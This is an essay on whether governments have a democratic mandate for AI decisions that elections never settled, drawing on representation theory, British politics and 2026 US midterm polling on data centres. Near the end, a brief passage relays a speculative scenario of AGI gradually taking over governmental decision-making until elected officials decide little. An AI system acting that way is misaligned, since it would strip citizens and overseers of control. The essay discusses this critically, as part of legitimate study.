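# Democratic mandates for AI decisions that elections never settled

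## What a mandate is and how AI decisions come to lack one

In a representative democracy, a party that wins an election usually claims a mandate for what it does next. A mandate is the authority to take a particular decision because voters chose a government that proposed it. For example, a party that campaigns on a new tax and wins has a mandate to introduce it. Governments also make many decisions that no party put to voters. Some of these now concern artificial intelligence, such as whether to regulate the companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) or whether officials may test those models before the public can use them.

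Many of the cases come from Britain, where Labour won the last general election under Keir Starmer in July 2024. Andy Burnham has since become prime minister without a second general election, as the British system allows, so the person now deciding on AI did not lead the winning campaign.

### Consent before a decision, answerability after it

Manin, Przeworski and Stokes (1999), in *Elections and Representation*, describe the theory behind a winner's claim to a mandate. In this "mandate" view, parties explain during a campaign how their proposals would affect people's welfare, and citizens decide which proposals they want and whom to put in charge of them. An AI decision can lack a mandate because no party proposed it, because too few voters noticed the proposal for their choice to mean something, or because the winner did not do roughly what it said.

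A mandate is one form of authorisation, which is consent that people give before a decision. A referendum vote is another. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin, whose 1967 book *The Concept of Representation* is the common starting point for later work, used "authorisation" more narrowly, for the means by which a representative obtains office, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*. A government that wins a fair election is authorised in Pitkin's sense and has consent to govern, but it may have no consent for a specific law on AI.

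Accountability is the power of voters, courts or parliament to demand reasons and impose consequences after a decision. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge pointed out that people use the word to mean either explaining what one did and why, or being punished for it. Przeworski, Stokes and Manin meant the second when they called governments accountable if citizens can keep in office those who perform well and remove those who do not. Voters can use that sanction once every few years, whereas a parliamentary committee can ask for reasons next week.

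A decision can be lawful without a mandate. The British Parliament may pass almost any law, even one the winning party never mentioned before the election, and an American president may use any power the Constitution or Congress has given the office. Judges reviewing such decisions ask whether the legal power exists and seldom consider campaign promises.

Legitimacy is a separate matter from a mandate, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes two senses of the word. In the descriptive sense, which the sociologist Max Weber used, a regime is legitimate if people believe in its authority. In the normative sense, a body is legitimate if it has the right to rule, which it may lack even if people obey it. The difference matters for AI because people can go along with a decision only because they have never heard of it. Philosophers also disagree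 over whether legitimacy depends on the procedure that produced a decision, the quality of the decision, or both. Someone who looks to procedure will worry more about a missing mandate than someone who looks to the quality of the policy, though an election is only one part of the procedure, and a bill that Parliament debated at length has been through another. John Rawls also held that legitimacy requires less than justice does, so a legitimate government can still pass an unjust law.

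### Delegates and trustees

The argument over how closely a representative must follow voters is much older than AI. In November 1774, Edmund Burke had just won one of Bristol's two seats in the House of Commons. The other winner, as Burke understood him, had supported binding instructions from the electors. Burke disagreed in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*. He said that constituents' wishes deserved great weight and that their interests came before his own, but that he also owed them his judgement and would betray them by giving it up to their opinion. He thought laws came out of argument, so it made no sense to reach the conclusion before the discussion, or to leave it to people three hundred miles from those who heard the arguments. He called Parliament "a deliberative assembly of one nation" and held that a member for Bristol represented the whole nation.

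Theorists call Burke's kind of representative a trustee, as opposed to a delegate, who carries out constituents' expressed wishes. Burke used the word "mandates" for orders that a member must obey even against conscience, and he said that no such thing existed in the law of the land. The looser modern mandate gives a government a claim to act, and perhaps a moral duty to do so, but no court will enforce it.

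Trustees remain accountable to voters. Burke lost support in Bristol over his positions on Irish trade and relief for Catholics, and in 1780 he withdrew from the contest there when defeat looked certain.

Pitkin named the dispute the mandate-independence controversy and thought both sides were right about what "representation" means, because a representative who only relays instructions is hardly acting and one who ignores the people concerned is hardly representing them. She concluded that representatives need not follow voters' wishes on every point but must give them some weight. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry draws a test from her work, that citizens should judge representatives by the reasons they give for going against constituents' preferences. This test is hard to apply to AI because the public has not yet formed a preference on many questions.

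In 2003, Mansbridge distinguished promissory representation, in which voters judge representatives by their campaign promises, from anticipatory representation, in which representatives do what they expect voters to reward at the next election, whatever anyone promised at the last one. She also described gyroscopic representation, in which voters choose someone who thinks as they do and rely on that person's judgment. She considered all three legitimate. A minister who brings in an AI law that no party promised therefore has a respectable defence, which is that voters can judge the law at the next election. That defence depends on voters being able to see what happened and still being able to do something about it.

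### How AI strains the link between elections and decisions

Parliaments typically sit for four or five years, and the US House of Representatives for two, but AI models change within months. Five months before Britain voted in 2024, Lazar and Pascal (2024), in *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*, described GPT-4 as OpenAI's most advanced model and judged existing systems far from human level at everything except, perhaps, language. By October 2026 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, was telling Parliament that AI agents could increasingly act on their own and that the government had to prepare for serious incidents in which they went beyond their instructions. One of the models that the government's AI Security Institute was then testing, Gemini 4 Argon, did not exist when Labour wrote its manifesto. Wars and pandemics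 also arrive between elections, and nobody expects parties to foresee them, but surprises from AI come more regularly. A campaign in 2024 could have settled a general question, such as whether the state should be able to stop a dangerous release, but not what to do about a particular model two years later.

The subject is also technical, which Burke would have taken as a reason to leave it to Parliament, but few MPs are experts either. Ministers rely on the AI Security Institute and its more than 100 specialists, who in turn depend on the companies. The cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the Institute relies on voluntary cooperation. This does not guarantee that the Institute gets access to a model before release, or that any action follows when it and the developer disagree about the model's safety. The judgement that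 voters entrust to a minister therefore depends partly on what developers agree to show.

Technical subjects also tend to have low salience, meaning that they weigh little in how a person votes. Coleman (2026), in *Andy Burnham needs a 'sovereign and safe AI' policy*, wanted Labour to take up AI as a cause but doubted that Burnham's constituents were worried much about access to Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models. This is one commentator's impression, and polling would be better evidence. If it is right, a government could do almost anything on AI without much fear of the next election, and the anticipatory defence is much weaker.

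People outside government make many of the decisions about AI. Lazar and Pascal asked who was choosing to build artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can match the median person at any cognitive task. Their answer was "a few people at even fewer tech companies". Some of those companies have asked the public for its views. Lazar and Pascal welcomed this but denied that it amounts to democratic control, because the companies have already set the agenda and decided where input is welcome.

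The problem is worse for a country such as Britain. The committee noted that firms based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop the majority of the most advanced models. British voters do not elect the governments best placed to restrain those firms. An American legislator might feel some responsibility towards British voters, which Mansbridge calls surrogate representation, but they could not vote that legislator out.

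Finally, accountability comes after a decision, so it helps least when the decision cannot be undone. Some developers release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone can download and run a copy. The committee described such models as difficult to control once released, and it listed weak safeguards for irreversible release among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Voters can throw out the ministers who allowed a harmful release, but the copies will still be in circulation. Most AI decisions are easier to reverse. Parliament can amend a clumsy reporting rule in a year or two, and a department can cancel a contract. It therefore seems reasonable to ask for more consent in advance the harder a decision would be to reverse.

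### Four kinds of AI decision without a mandate

Governments sometimes do not act on their promises. Labour's 2024 election manifesto pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to Computer Weekly. *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that by December 2026 Burnham had set out four principles for AI but had not committed to new laws. Not legislating is also a decision, and voters had consented to the opposite. This would be a clear breach for a delegate, while a trustee could argue that circumstances had changed but would owe an explanation.

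Governments also make AI decisions they never promised. In October 2026 the government tabled a late amendment to a cyber security bill that would let it inspect AI developers anywhere in the world and require tests of their models. In response, Smith (2026) asked in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* where the democratic scrutiny was. Ministers could reply that the 2024 pledge covers the new powers, since both concern binding rules for AI companies. Whether a decision was promised is therefore open to argument, and depends largely on how specific a promise must be before it authorises anything.

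The need for a decision may also arise after the election. Narayan announced in October 2026 that officials were planning how government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm. No party broke its word or hid its intentions, but voters had no chance to consent, short of an early election or a referendum. They have to rely on ministers' judgement and on whatever Parliament can find out about the plans.

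Companies make the remaining decisions, above all which models to build and when to release them. In 2016 Sam Altman of OpenAI told *The New Yorker* that the company was planning a way for people across much of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board. OpenAI never did so, according to Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, a polemic against the leading developers. The article predicts that the public, given a vote, would probably end the whole enterprise. It bases this partly on a 2026 Pew survey in which half of American adults said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, though that falls well short of wanting to end AI development.

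Companies routinely launch products without consulting voters. Steven Boykey Sidley, in Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires*, accepts the usual arrangement, in which customers decide what is worth buying and governments step in against harms they can measure, such as those from poisons. But Sidley argues that this arrangement fails for AI because nobody can trace how a system nudges people's beliefs, so regulators have nothing to measure. Sidley ends the column by calling for a public vote, while admitting to having no idea what the question on the ballot would be.

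A government that leaves a choice to companies is also making a choice. Burnham said in September 2026 that governments must take the biggest decisions over AI, as Koopman (2026) reported in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*. The committee likewise concluded that a government accountable to Parliament must decide which risks society should accept. If they are right, a government that passes no law makes that choice on the public's behalf, and voters may ask it to justify the choice like any other.

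In these cases somebody usually has the legal power to decide. The open questions are when a government may legitimately decide an AI issue that voters never settled, and which means can supply the missing consent or accountability. The candidates are elections and manifesto promises, second chambers of parliaments, legal limits on ministers, referendums, and citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lottery.

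## What an election can and cannot authorise

A voter in a general election makes one choice, and the winning party then claims approval for every item in a programme of dozens. Each party combines its positions on tax, health, policing and everything else into one bundle, so voters who like parts of several bundles have to pick one. Many voters decide for other reasons altogether, such as a candidate's character or dislike of the people in office. The electoral system can also turn a modest lead in votes into a much larger lead in seats. In 2024, Labour won nearly two thirds of the seats in the House of Commons with about a third of the vote. A Labour minister could cite that result as approval for binding rules on AI companies, although nobody who voted Labour could accept the tax plans and turn down the AI pledge.

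### One vote for many policies

The weakest stage is inferring that voters consented to every item. In 1976 the political scientists Douglas Rae and Hans Daudt described a puzzle that shows how wrong this inference can be. They named it after Moisei Ostrogorski, an early critic of parties who wanted to replace them with temporary single-issue leagues. The puzzle can be shown with five voters, two parties called X and Y, and three issues. Each voter supports the party they agree with on more issues. The table shows which party's position each voter prefers on each issue.

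| Voter | Tax | Health | AI | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | Y | Y |
| 2 | Y | X | Y | Y |
| 3 | Y | Y | X | Y |
| 4 | X | X | X | X |
| 5 | X | X | X | X |
| Majority | X, 3 to 2 | X, 3 to 2 | X, 3 to 2 | Y, 3 to 2 |

Voters 1, 2 and 3 each agree with Y on two of the three issues, so they vote for Y, which wins by 3 to 2. But each of them sides with X on a different issue, and voters 4 and 5 prefer X on all three, so X's position has a 3 to 2 majority on tax, on health and on AI. If the new Y government claimed a mandate for its AI policy, it would be claiming support for a policy that most voters opposed, and the same is true of its tax and health policies.

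The paradox is limited because, if voters count issues equally, a party cannot win a two-way race while majorities averaging 75% or more oppose it across its whole programme. Suppose Y wins with a share f of the vote. Y's voters agree with X on fewer than half of the issues, and X's voters agree with X on at most all of them. Support for X's positions, averaged over the issues, is therefore below f/2 + (1 − f) = 1 − f/2, which is less than three quarters because f is more than half.

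A single item in a long programme has no such protection. If every one of a party's supporters disliked its AI policy but voted on the cost of living, the ballots would look exactly as they would if those supporters loved the policy. This case is probably closer to the real situation with AI than the paradox is, because voters give issues very unequal weight. *The American Voter*, a 1960 study by Angus Campbell and colleagues, argued that an issue can affect someone's vote only if the person has a view on it, cares about it, and thinks one party is closer to that view than the other. An election can authorise a particular AI policy only to the extent that voters met all three conditions.

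### Mandates as myth and as perception

The political theorist Robert Dahl argued in a 1990 essay, *Myth of the Presidential Mandate*, that presidents who claim a mandate for their policies are nearly always claiming something they cannot know. Dahl accepted that an election gives a president the legal powers of the office, but disputed the further claim that the result reveals what voters want done. Andrew Jackson first made that claim in the 1830s. Nobody could check it for more than a century, until there were proper sample surveys, which tended to count against it. Ronald Reagan claimed a mandate after winning just over half of the popular vote in 1980, but many of his voters seem mainly to have wanted to be rid of Jimmy Carter. Dahl also thought the myth did harm, because it raises the president above members of Congress, who have won elections too.

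Lawrence Grossback, David Peterson and James Stimson replied, in effect, that mandates matter even if Dahl is right about voters. In *Mandate Politics* (2006) they treated a mandate as an interpretation that politicians and journalists settle on after a surprising result. They found three such elections in the United States since the 1960s: Lyndon Johnson's win in 1964, Reagan's in 1980 and the Republican capture of Congress in 1994. After each one, members of Congress moved away from their usual voting records in the direction of the supposed message, then drifted back as other signals arrived.

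These two arguments are compatible because Dahl asked whether voters had consented, while Grossback and colleagues asked whether legislators acted as though voters had. A perceived mandate can lead legislators to pass an AI law that voters never consented to, and it gives an advantage to whoever gets their account of the election accepted first.

### The US midterms of November 2026

On 3 November 2026 Americans elected a new House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and many governors. Democrats won control of Congress. According to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), voter anger over AI data centres, the warehouses of servers that train and run AI models, helped shape key races.

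This makes the midterms a better test than the British election of 2024, since some candidates did campaign on AI, or at least on data centres. *The AI Election* (2026), a study by the advocacy group Tech Oversight, counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which advertisements called for holding technology companies to account. It counted only two Democratic ads mentioning Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. The 2026 count is generous, since it includes an ad that linked Nevada's governor to Elon Musk, describing Musk as a donor to Donald Trump. The group also claimed a mandate before anyone had voted, warning Democrats that returning to light-touch regulation would betray their campaign promises.

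According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), exit polls showed that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, reports from the same exit poll that 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community. Yet most Republicans voted for Republican candidates, whose party was much friendlier to data centres than the Democrats were. A Republican who won with those votes has no grounds to treat them as approval of a local data centre.

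A week after the election, Brent Buchanan, head of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, gave a very different figure, telling a webinar that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should now crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug makers.

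Election results might seem a safer guide than polls. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster) and looked at who lost. Of the 15 House Republicans defeated by the next day, 13 were boosters (87%), as were two of the five defeated Republican senators. The article gives the Senate figure as 60%, which would be right only if it counted as a third booster Senator Darlene Graham of South Carolina, whom it lists separately as the biggest recipient of donations from AI's backers.

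Newsweek concluded from its tally that boosters were the most likely to lose, but the article does not give the share of boosters among the Republicans who won. If that share was also near 87%, boosters were about as likely to lose as other Republicans. Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 on data centres against 1.97 for Democrats, so booster scores may well have been common in the party. The defeated members were also running in a bad year for Republicans, when closely divided seats are the first to fall, whatever their members think about AI.

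Some evidence points the other way. Christian Britschgi, writing in Reason, a libertarian magazine, called the midterms a data centre election but acknowledged that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. Britschgi took the finding from a post on X, and it has the same weakness as the Newsweek tally, because candidates choose what to advertise partly according to how their race is going. Britschgi argues that candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, so Democrats found it hard to stand out by opposing them. Something like this happened at the top of the ticket. Mills reported that Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican who lost, and Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat who won, both became more sceptical of data centres as election day approached.

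This looks like Mansbridge's anticipatory representation. An election can change policy this way before anyone votes, without giving anyone a mandate.

### Advertisements that left AI out

The companies and investors with the most at stake in AI policy spent heavily on the campaign, mostly through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on an election if they do not coordinate with candidates. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), an NPR report, put their spending on congressional races at $43.3 million by June. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were the main funders of Leading the Future, which wants a national approach to AI rules. Its network had $140 million by August, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group linked to Public First,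 which opposes federal efforts to freeze state laws without adequate federal safeguards.

Very little of this money was spent arguing about AI to voters. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that most advertisements by AI super PACs in the state did not mention AI explicitly, while polls showed that most voters were sceptical of it. Critics of the industry's spending had catalogued over 175 ads for federal and state candidates by August, and researchers told the Arizona Capitol Times that most of those did not discuss AI either. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that groups presented themselves differently to different audiences. One ad told Utah voters that they could trust a Democrat, Ben McAdams, who had "fought back against MAGA", the movement around Trump. Another called a Texas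 Republican, Chris Gober, a "MAGA warrior".

The race that came closest to a debate on AI safety was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Alex Bores, one of the candidates, had co-sponsored a state law that requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. Groups linked to OpenAI's investors and to Anthropic spent more than $15 million in total attacking and defending him. An early attack ad argued that such state laws would create a chaotic patchwork of rules. But a later one, described in a CNN report carried by KEYT, criticised Bores for having worked at Palantir, whose software immigration officers use. A co-founder of Palantir was among the backers of the network that paid for the ad.

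These advertisements make it hard to claim a mandate for the industry's agenda. Voters who elect a candidate for promising to fight Trump, or to fight for him, have not agreed to anything about AI, and most could not have known that the candidate came with an AI policy. The industry's losses are ambiguous for the same reason. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost. Public First, a rival group, called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. That is a strong reading of contests in which the industry's own ads avoided AI, though opponents sometimes raised it. In South Carolina, where AI groups had spent $4.5 million on Graham, the Democrat Annie Andrews ran ads against "Data Center Darline" and won.

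Campaign money may still be useful after a loss. The researcher Molly White told NPR that the winning side would use its victories to threaten other candidates thinking of taking a position on AI. If that works, campaign groups can create the kind of perceived mandate that Grossback and colleagues described.

### Why the polls gave such different answers

Depending on the poll, the share of voters who said AI and data centres mattered to them ranged from one in a hundred to more than half. The table gives the main results and the substance of each question.

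| What the pollster asked | Share choosing AI or data centres | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| How big a factor were AI and data centres in your vote? (NBC exit poll) | 56% crucial or major | Lundry |
| The same kind of question on AI data centres (AP Voter Poll) | About 25% crucial | Lundry |
| How much did candidates' positions on data centres influence your vote? (TrueDot, half of sample) | 57% a lot or some | Lundry |
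| Did those positions influence your vote at all, and if so how much? (TrueDot, other half) | 33% influenced | Lundry |
| Which issue mattered most to your vote? (TrueDot, 15 options) | 3% | Lundry |
| What is the most important issue facing the country? (NBC poll, October) | 3% | Reason |
| What drove your vote? (Cygnal, after the election) | 1% | Mills |

Most of the difference comes from whether people rate issues or choose between them. In a rating question, a voter can call every issue a major factor, and many do. In NBC's exit poll, 90% called government corruption a major factor, 89% the cost of living, 74% the war in Iran and 73% immigration enforcement, all well ahead of AI. When people have to name one issue, the shares add up to 100% and second choices aren't counted. If a hundred voters all cared most about prices and next most about data centres, a rating question would accurately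 show data centres as a major factor for everyone, and a single-choice question would accurately put them at zero.

Even a major issue can look less important when voters may name only one. In July, Pew Research Center asked registered voters to say in their own words which issue they most wanted candidates to talk about, and 29% gave an economic one (*As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, 2026). AI did not reach the 4% needed to appear in the published list. When Pew let people rate each issue in the autumn, 84% called the economy very important to their vote (Hartig, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, 2026).

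The polling firm TrueDot measured the effect of question wording by splitting its sample at random. One half was asked how much influence there was, which assumed there was some. The other half first got the chance to say there was none. The answers differed by 24 percentage points, although the two groups were similar and answered in the same week. OpenAI paid for the poll, and a company building data centres would presumably prefer the lower number, but random assignment makes the gap hard to dismiss.

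Poll results also depend on the list of possible answers. A voter who opposes a data centre because it will push up electricity bills has to choose between "data centres" and "the cost of living" if a single-choice poll lists both. In TrueDot's survey, higher electricity bills were the leading worry about data centres, at 23%, against 15% for harms from AI itself. But *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), from Harvard's Salata Institute, reported that people worried more about what the buildings would do to life in the community. Either way, much of the opposition is to the building rather than to AI. Some questions, like NBC's, also combine AI and data centres, so a voter who objects only to a substation is counted in the total for AI.

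Cygnal's 1% deserves less weight than the other numbers because it was reported in a webinar remark, without the full list of options, though it is in line with two separate polls at 3%. The exit poll figures may not be fully independent, since the American television networks have long shared one exit poll, and CBS and NBC both reported that 76% opposed a local data centre.

To judge a mandate, it would help to know how many people would have voted differently if the candidates had swapped positions on data centres. None of these polls measured that. The number is probably well below the 56% who called AI and data centres a factor, since most of those people had other reasons to vote as they did. It could be above 3%, because an issue can tip a vote without being the most important one. In a close race, even a few per cent would matter a lot.

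### What people want from AI rules

People's preferences on AI regulation are much clearer than how much the issue affects their votes. *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports a February 2026 poll of 2,509 US adults by the Program for Public Consultation, a non-partisan research group at the University of Maryland. In the poll, 80% supported a federal agency to monitor and regulate AI, as did 79% of Republicans. Requiring new AI programs to pass a government test before they make critical decisions, for example on loans, hiring or insurance claims, had 78% support, and an international treaty to regulate large-scale AI had 77%. The report lists Voice of the People as a partner but names no funder.

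The group then polled another 19,564 adults in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive House districts that would decide the midterms. In every one, majorities of both parties supported all of these proposals. The group tells respondents about each proposal before asking for a recommendation, so its figures are closer to what people would think after a short briefing than to what they already believed. Opinions this lightly held can change as people learn more.

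Pew's July survey of 3,554 adults shows why those preferences had so little chance to affect the vote. On AI policy, 22% agreed with the Democrats, 23% with the Republicans, and 51% with neither. No other policy in the survey had nearly as many people agreeing with neither party; on the economy it was 25%. So the third condition in *The American Voter* failed for about half the public. A person may strongly favour government tests for AI and still have no way to vote for them, because neither party seems to offer them.

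The parties in Congress may not have offered voters much of a choice on AI. In Newsweek's scorecard, the average Republican and the average Democrat were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security, and differed clearly only on data centres. Bipartisan support for a policy weakens the case that an election authorised it, because voters cannot choose between parties on a subject where the parties agree. This similarity also helps to explain why candidates talked about other subjects. In April, only 6% of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026).

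Opinion on data centres moved quickly during the campaign. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) recorded a rise in opposition from 42% in December 2025 to 63% in July. In May, registered voters polled by Napolitan News Service (2026) favoured a new data centre in their community by 49% to 40%, and split 42% to 41% between a candidate who wanted to build them and one who wanted a ban. By the last week of October, 52% of likely voters in the *National Pre-election Study* (2026) thought new data centres were bad for the country and 26% thought they were good. The questions differ, so the polls cannot be combined into one trend. Still, someone elected in November on opposition that had grown so quickly should be careful about treating it as a settled instruction for the next two or four years.

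### What the midterms authorised

A few winners have a fair claim to a mandate on data centres. Gina Hinojosa beat Abbott in Texas after promising to halt new data centre approvals, and PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) also found hard-line positions in the platforms of the Democrats who won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia. Hinojosa's promise dealt with something a governor can influence, and most voters across the country held the same view. It was also public and prominent, so Texans could not reasonably complain of having had no warning if she stops approvals in 2027. Local voters decided the matter more directly for their own towns, taking the anti-development side in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

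The claim is weaker for Congress. Its members won on separate platforms, in states that want different things, and offered no single plan for data centres. The Democratic adviser Andrew Mamo, who worked on campaigns in Texas and Michigan, was wary of reading a national mandate into opposition to data centres, and noted that parts of the country want economic development. Congress could more safely make data centre operators pay for the power lines they need. Support for this was 86% in Cygnal's *National Voter Briefing* (2026), but Republican leaders had proposed a bill with a similar aim before the election, so voters were hardly choosing between the parties on this issue either.

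The elections authorised nothing specific on the safety of AI models. People favour testing and a regulator by large margins, but few candidates made either the centre of a campaign, half the public agreed with neither party, and worries about power bills or the look of a data centre are not views on what tests a model should have to pass before release. A Congress that passed such rules would have public opinion behind it and the ordinary power to legislate, but not a mandate. A Congress that did nothing would also lack a mandate, and its members would be acting against what most of their constituents told pollsters they wanted.

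Federal override, known as pre-emption, is a law that stops states from enforcing their own AI rules. It was the main aim of the industry's political spending. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported a year before the midterms that an offshoot of Leading the Future would buy advertisements promoting federal regulation instead of state regulation. The network's ads for candidates mostly left the subject out, so voters neither consented to override by electing the candidates it backed nor voted to protect state laws by defeating them.

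Polls give little help here. The 80% who want a federal AI agency did not say that it should replace what states do, and a person can want both. When Napolitan asked who should make decisions about data centres, 37% chose state governments, 30% local ones and 25% the federal government. That question is about planning and licensing, so the answers may not carry over to rules for AI models. Members of the new Congress who vote on override will be using their own judgement on something their voters were hardly asked about. Supporters of override will also need votes from both parties, because most legislation needs 60 of the 100 senators to pass.

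## The argument over decisions nobody promised

Elections seldom settle anything specific about AI, yet legislators in Washington and ministers in London will go on making decisions about it. Some people conclude that they have no right to. The strict argument for this has three premises:

1. A government may exercise power over citizens only if the citizens have authorised it.
2. Citizens authorise a decision only if, when they voted, they could have known about it and could have chosen otherwise.
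3. No party offered voters this AI decision.

If all three are true, the decision is illegitimate, however sensible it may be.

This kind of argument predates AI. *No Mandate* (1971), a leading article in The Spectator, appeared on 23 October, five days before the House of Commons voted on joining the European Communities (the forerunner of the European Union). It argued that MPs take their authority from the people who elect them and that most people opposed entry. Its complaint was that entry was irrevocable, whereas voters are supposed to be able to change their minds every five years and choose different people with different policies. It did not object to every law that voters had not approved.

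In *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, the philosopher Joe Slater (2025) explains why authorisation matters by comparing the public to an employer. An assistant who orders new furniture without asking has wronged the employer, even if the employer would have ordered the same furniture. Similarly, Slater argues, a society loses some autonomy when others take important decisions for it, even if they choose exactly what the public would have chosen. Slater adds that people cannot authorise something they know nothing about. That supports much of the strict argument, but Slater's standard is looser because it counts voting for representatives as a form of authorisation. Sometimes the public need only indicate a general direction, much as an employer can tell an assistant to use their own judgement about furniture.

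### Does every decision need consent?

In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), the economist Joseph Schumpeter described democracy as a method of choosing rulers, in which politicians compete for votes and the winners acquire the power to decide. He thought voters who then try to direct the winners misunderstand their part in the system. The political theorist Bernard Manin drew a milder conclusion from history in *The Principles of Representative Government* (1997). Representative governments founded since the late eighteenth century have not made representatives' promises legally binding, he noted, so some independence from voters is part of the design. On either view, an AI law that nobody promised is legitimate for the same reason as most other laws, which is that elected representatives passed it.

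Both replies depend on elections continuing as before. Schumpeter's winners hold power because a competitor can take it from them, and Manin listed representatives' independence alongside regular elections, freedom to express political opinions, and public debate. So neither reply covers a decision that weakens electoral competition, or one that nobody has debated. Schumpeter's version also permits too much. A party could campaign on hospitals, win, and ban home computers the following week, and Schumpeter would accept this in principle, though most voters would object.

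Philip Pettit, a philosopher in the republican tradition, is more concerned with whether citizens can control those in power than with whether they agreed in advance. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) summarises his definition of freedom as non-domination: a person is free if nobody has an unchecked capacity to interfere arbitrarily in their life, whether or not anyone uses it. On this view, a government can pass an AI law it never promised if the people affected can challenge the law and have a real chance of changing it. Pettit applied the same idea to private power, so a government that leaves AI companies alone may also expose citizens to domination.

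Rost points out that people can contest a decision only if they can tell when it is arbitrary. If a superintelligence had authority over some area of government, Rost argues, people could no longer follow its reasoning well enough to do this. The other checks would weaken at the same time, since they all depend on the same human capacity for oversight. This is a good reason not to rely on contestation alone when the decision is whether to build such a system, but it gives little reason to worry about an ordinary safety law, which lawyers and journalists can read.

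Jürgen Habermas and other deliberative democrats hold that a law is legitimate if it comes out of open discussion among free and equal citizens. An unpromised law can meet this standard if ministers publish their reasons, critics reply and ministers take the replies seriously. But it is usually the government that judges when there has been enough discussion. On the day of the 1971 vote, the prime minister, Edward Heath, told MPs that no issue in 25 years had been so thoroughly discussed, according to Hansard (1971), the official record of Parliament. Heath may well have been right, but most people were still against the proposal.

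### Could voters have known, and was doing nothing any better?

If citizens authorise only what they could have known about and rejected, they never authorised much of the law. In March 1975 Margaret Thatcher, then leader of the opposition, read the Commons a newspaper letter making this point. Its writer noted that Parliament had passed laws on race relations and abortion, and had ended hanging, against the wishes of 70 to 80% of voters, if the polls were right.

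Thatcher was opposing a referendum on European Communities membership that Labour had promised in two manifestos. She argued that even this promise gave Labour no mandate, because it had won with only about 38% of the votes cast. A minister, Gerald Fowler, asked whether the Conservatives had a mandate to join. She replied that anyone who believed in parliamentary sovereignty had to accept that they did, which makes "mandate" another word for legal power. A strict standard, applied evenly, would have ruled out both joining and holding a referendum on membership. Harold Lever, later a Labour minister, had suggested in 1972 that the first referendum should ask whether the British wanted to introduce referendums. Nobody had authorised that question either, so at some point citizens have to rely on a procedure they never voted on.

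Some decisions also concern events that no party could have foreseen. A government limited to its promises would have to stand still when an AI system caused a new kind of harm, and few voters would want that. (Ministers who act alone in an emergency raise a further problem, because they may bypass Parliament as well as voters.)

The biggest problem for the strict argument is that inaction usually lacks a mandate too. In July 1971 the Labour MP Raphael Tuck told Heath that neither the government nor Parliament had a mandate "either to enter or to oppose entry" (Hansard, 1971). Tuck wanted an election or a referendum to settle it. In the meantime Britain had to be either in or out, and voters had authorised neither. Similarly, no large party has asked voters for permission to let companies build superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual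 tasks. The strict argument therefore rules out every option, including inaction, so it doesn't help anyone choose among them.

A defender can answer that the status quo deserves priority, so governments need consent to change things but not to leave them as they are. This was reasonable in 1971 because the status quo kept the choice open, and Britain could stay out for another two years and still join later. It does not work well for AI, because leaving the law alone permits very rapid change, and keeping the choice open may require a new law.

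### When judging afterwards is not enough

Most of these replies rely on the next election, when voters can punish a government for what it did. This check works badly in three situations.

An election cannot undo some decisions, such as allowing the release of an open-weight model.

Voters may also be unable to tell whom to blame. The Commons approved entry to the European Communities by 356 votes to 244, with 69 Labour MPs voting with the Conservative government, so a voter angry about entry could not simply punish one party and reward the other. If an AI model did serious harm, the developer, the officials who tested it and the foreign government that allowed its release could each plausibly blame the others.

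The decision may also shift power away from voters before they get to judge it. Lazar and Pascal describe how this could happen without a coup. If artificial general intelligence were better than people at governing, officials would have good reason to hand over one task after another, and eventually let the system set priorities. Elections might continue, but the winners would decide very little. This is speculative, but if it is at all plausible, voters would need their say at the start, while each step still looks like a sensible saving.

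### Hanging, 1964 to 1969

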